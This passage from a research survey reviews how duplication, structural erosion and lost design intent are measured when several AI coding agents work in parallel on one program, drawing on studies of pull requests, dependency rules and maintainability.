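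Some of the conflicts reflect disagreements about how to organise the program. In the merges that Xu and colleagues replayed, 26.8% of the conflicts arose because one agent had changed a file that the other had deleted. Another 15.1% arose because both agents had created the same file with different contents. Git may report no conflict when agents do the same job in different files. Subramanian and colleagues found 6,945 pairs of pull requests with nearly identical titles, and 79.6% of them had no changed file in common. Similar titles don't prove that the agents did the same work, but these pairs suggest that textual conflicts reveal only part of the duplication.

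Project maintainers catch some of it. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) studied the same 33,596 pull requests as Xu and colleagues. Projects had merged 71.5% of them. The researchers sampled 600 of the rejected pull requests and recorded the main reason for rejection for the 562 that were still accessible.

| Main reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| No meaningful attention from a person | 228 |
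| Duplicate of another pull request | 142 |
| Failed the project's automatic checks | 99 |
| Incorrect or incomplete code | 34 |
| Unwanted feature | 24 |
| Other | 35 |

Duplication was therefore the main reason for about 43% of the rejections where a person had engaged with the pull request. Not all of these were collisions between parallel agents. One maintainer closed a pull request because another had combined several related changes, which may have been routine consolidation, and people may have written some of the competing pull requests. Ehsani and colleagues also balanced their sample across five makes of agent, but OpenAI's Codex had written nearly two-thirds of the pull requests in the full collection, so the sample's proportions don't apply directly to that collection.

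The study has no category for semantic conflicts, which projects usually discover after merging both changes. Ehsani and colleagues examined only why projects didn't merge certain pull requests, so the study also leaves out duplicates that were merged because nobody noticed them. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and newer agents may do better or worse.

### Collisions outside the pull requests

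Some collisions don't show up in a pull request. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that separate working copies isolate the code but not the running program. Parallel agents can still share network ports, databases and outside services, so one agent's test can fail because another has changed the data.

Carlini's account from February 2026 and Sumner's account of his work that May both describe collisions. Such accounts from practitioners show what can go wrong but not how often, because people are more likely to describe a memorable collision than a day without one.

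### Checking dependency rules

All these counts rely on a failed test, a failed merge or a person noticing a problem. Two price screens that each work but don't match may cause no failure and go unnoticed. Researchers have tried several ways to detect a loss of design intent when every test passes.

A team can write rules for which parts of a program may use which others and check the code against them automatically. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) found 184 such rules in the instruction files of 115 open-source projects. In the shop, a rule could allow only the price module to import the database. It would catch an agent's bulk update that changed the database directly from another file, but not Agent B's original function, which was in the same file as the cache.

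At least 33 of the rules, or 18%, were already false when somebody wrote them. One project told agents not to import a certain library in its business code, which already contained 107 imports of it. Ghimire and Damian think many of these rules describe the architecture a team wants, not the one it has. An agent that reads both the rule and the code gets contradictory guidance. A checker also has to separate new violations from old ones, or nobody will notice when an agent adds another.

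Only 14 of the 7,480 later commits that touched code covered by the rules added a new violation. The rate was 0.29% for commits with signs of an agent's involvement and 0.16% for the rest, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. Ghimire and Damian estimate that a firm answer would take about 54,000 commits. They didn't separate parallel agents from agents working alone, and their checker read only imports, so code could pass every check and still lose most of its design intent.

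### Counting duplicated logic

Duplication is a promising sign to look for, because a planner or agent that knows a function exists has less reason to have it written again. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 75 chains of five tasks. Each task started a new session on the code left by the previous ones. The researchers counted an existing function as rewritten if the agent didn't call it but called at least 80% of the functions that the existing function relied on.

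The share of chains containing a rewritten function rose from 13.8% after the first task to 50.8% after the fifth, while the share of tests passed barely changed. The agents read nearly all the relevant functions they had written earlier, but their reuse rate fell from 83.9% to 69.1%. Duplication therefore doesn't always mean that an agent lacked information.

Agents working one at a time also produced duplicates, so duplicates in a parallel project don't prove that parallel work caused them. Cursor, for example, didn't report how many SQL packages a single agent would have built. Counting duplicates can also miss two functions that do the same job by different methods, and it can't detect incompatible ideas that share no logic.

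### Measuring the structure

Poor structure can also be measured without knowing what the designers intended. Larsen and Moghaddam (*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, 2026) compared 74 Java projects that had adopted coding agents with 77 similar projects that showed no sign of them. They counted "architectural smells", which are patterns that often make a program hard to change, such as packages that depend on each other in a circle. In the six months after adoption, the number of smells hardly changed (+1.1%), while the amount of code grew by 12.8%. Smells per thousand lines therefore fell by 6.7% because there was more code, not because there were fewer smells.

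Six months may be too short for an architecture to decay, and the researchers didn't record how many agents worked at once. They also note that smells are only a substitute for measuring the gap between the actual and intended architecture, because nobody had recorded the intended one.

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, found a clearer decline when a single agent kept extending its own program. They measured how far the complexity of a program had become concentrated in a few complicated functions. Each function has a weight of

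number of independent paths through it × √(lines of code),

and "erosion" is the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. For example, a function with 16 paths and 100 lines has a weight of 160. If the rest of the program consists of ten functions with four paths and 25 lines each, their combined weight is 200, and the erosion is 160/360, or 44%.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs, and the agents' code was about twice as eroded as the code in 473 open-source Python projects. Telling the agents to write better code made their early code cleaner but didn't slow the decline. Because some decay happens even when one agent works alone, any test of parallel agents needs a single-agent comparison. Erosion covers only part of conceptual integrity.

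Software Improvement Group applied measures of this kind to parallel agents' work when it rated Cursor's browser, but it had no single-agent version for comparison.

### Making a later change

A more direct way to test a design is to have somebody change the program. Suppose the shop wants to record when each price last changed. If every change goes through `set_price`, an agent only has to edit that function. If other functions also write to the database, the agent has to find them all, and the record will be wrong if it misses one.

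Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, had agents do the same later tasks twice, once on human-written code and once on code containing the agent's own earlier changes. The agents succeeded 5.6 percentage points less often on the code they had changed. About two-thirds of the versions they had changed already failed some earlier tests. When the changed code passed all of those tests and hadn't already solved the new task, the disadvantage disappeared.

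In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the contents of some functions, had an agent rewrite them, and kept only versions that passed the existing tests. Agents then tried to resolve a reported issue in either the rewritten or the original code. The agents did worse on the rewritten code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points.

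The choice of tasks may explain the disagreement. In the experiment by Patel and colleagues, the later issue usually concerned the functions an agent had just rewritten. More than a quarter of Pan and colleagues' later tasks were independent of the earlier ones, and the programs were small, with a median of 1,744 lines. Patel and colleagues also found that the clearest warning signs were subtle differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors. Standard complexity measures mostly didn't explain the failures, which is another reason not to rely on structure alone.

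A later change tests only the parts of the design that it touches, so the result depends on which changes the researchers choose. In both studies, agents worked one after another. Researchers could extend the method to parallel work by having one agent build a product, having a group of agents separately build the same product in parallel, and then testing both versions with the same later changes.

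*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) shows that code survival, an easier measure based on the theory that badly designed code soon needs changing, can be unreliable. Depending on the method, the same code by the agent Devin seemed to last longer than human code or to need changes sooner. In one project, later commits modified 17.2% of the lines that agents had written under human supervision and 93.2% of the human lines. In another, they modified 73.3% of the supervised agent lines and 1.3% of the human lines.

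### Asking an expert

An expert can judge qualities that are hard to measure, such as whether two screens belong to the same product. Experts have reviewed the work of parallel agents, as Lattner did with Carlini's compiler. But a review of one program doesn't show whether a single agent would have made the same design choices.

Routine review may catch much less. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 617 pull requests to one Python project. For each, they found the new function that most resembled an existing one and scored the similarity. The average was 0.29 for agents' pull requests and 0.15 for people's. Yet across a wider set of Python projects, reviewers' comments expressed less anger and disgust about agents' work than about people's. Huang and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less careful. But the tone of a comment is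 weak evidence of what a reviewer noticed, and the similarity scores came from only one project.

Reviewing each pull request separately also makes it hard to judge how the parts fit together. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) cites research by Konrad and colleagues in which rewording a prompt was enough to produce a differently structured system for the same task. Ten agents with slightly different instructions could therefore submit ten designs that are each reasonable but don't fit together in one product, and a reviewer might approve them all.

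To judge whether parallel work makes a product's design less coherent, an expert would need to see the whole product and know its design intent. Researchers could give experts several products built from the same specification, some by one agent and some by many, without revealing which were which. Because the experts would still judge partly by taste, several of them would have to rate each product independently.
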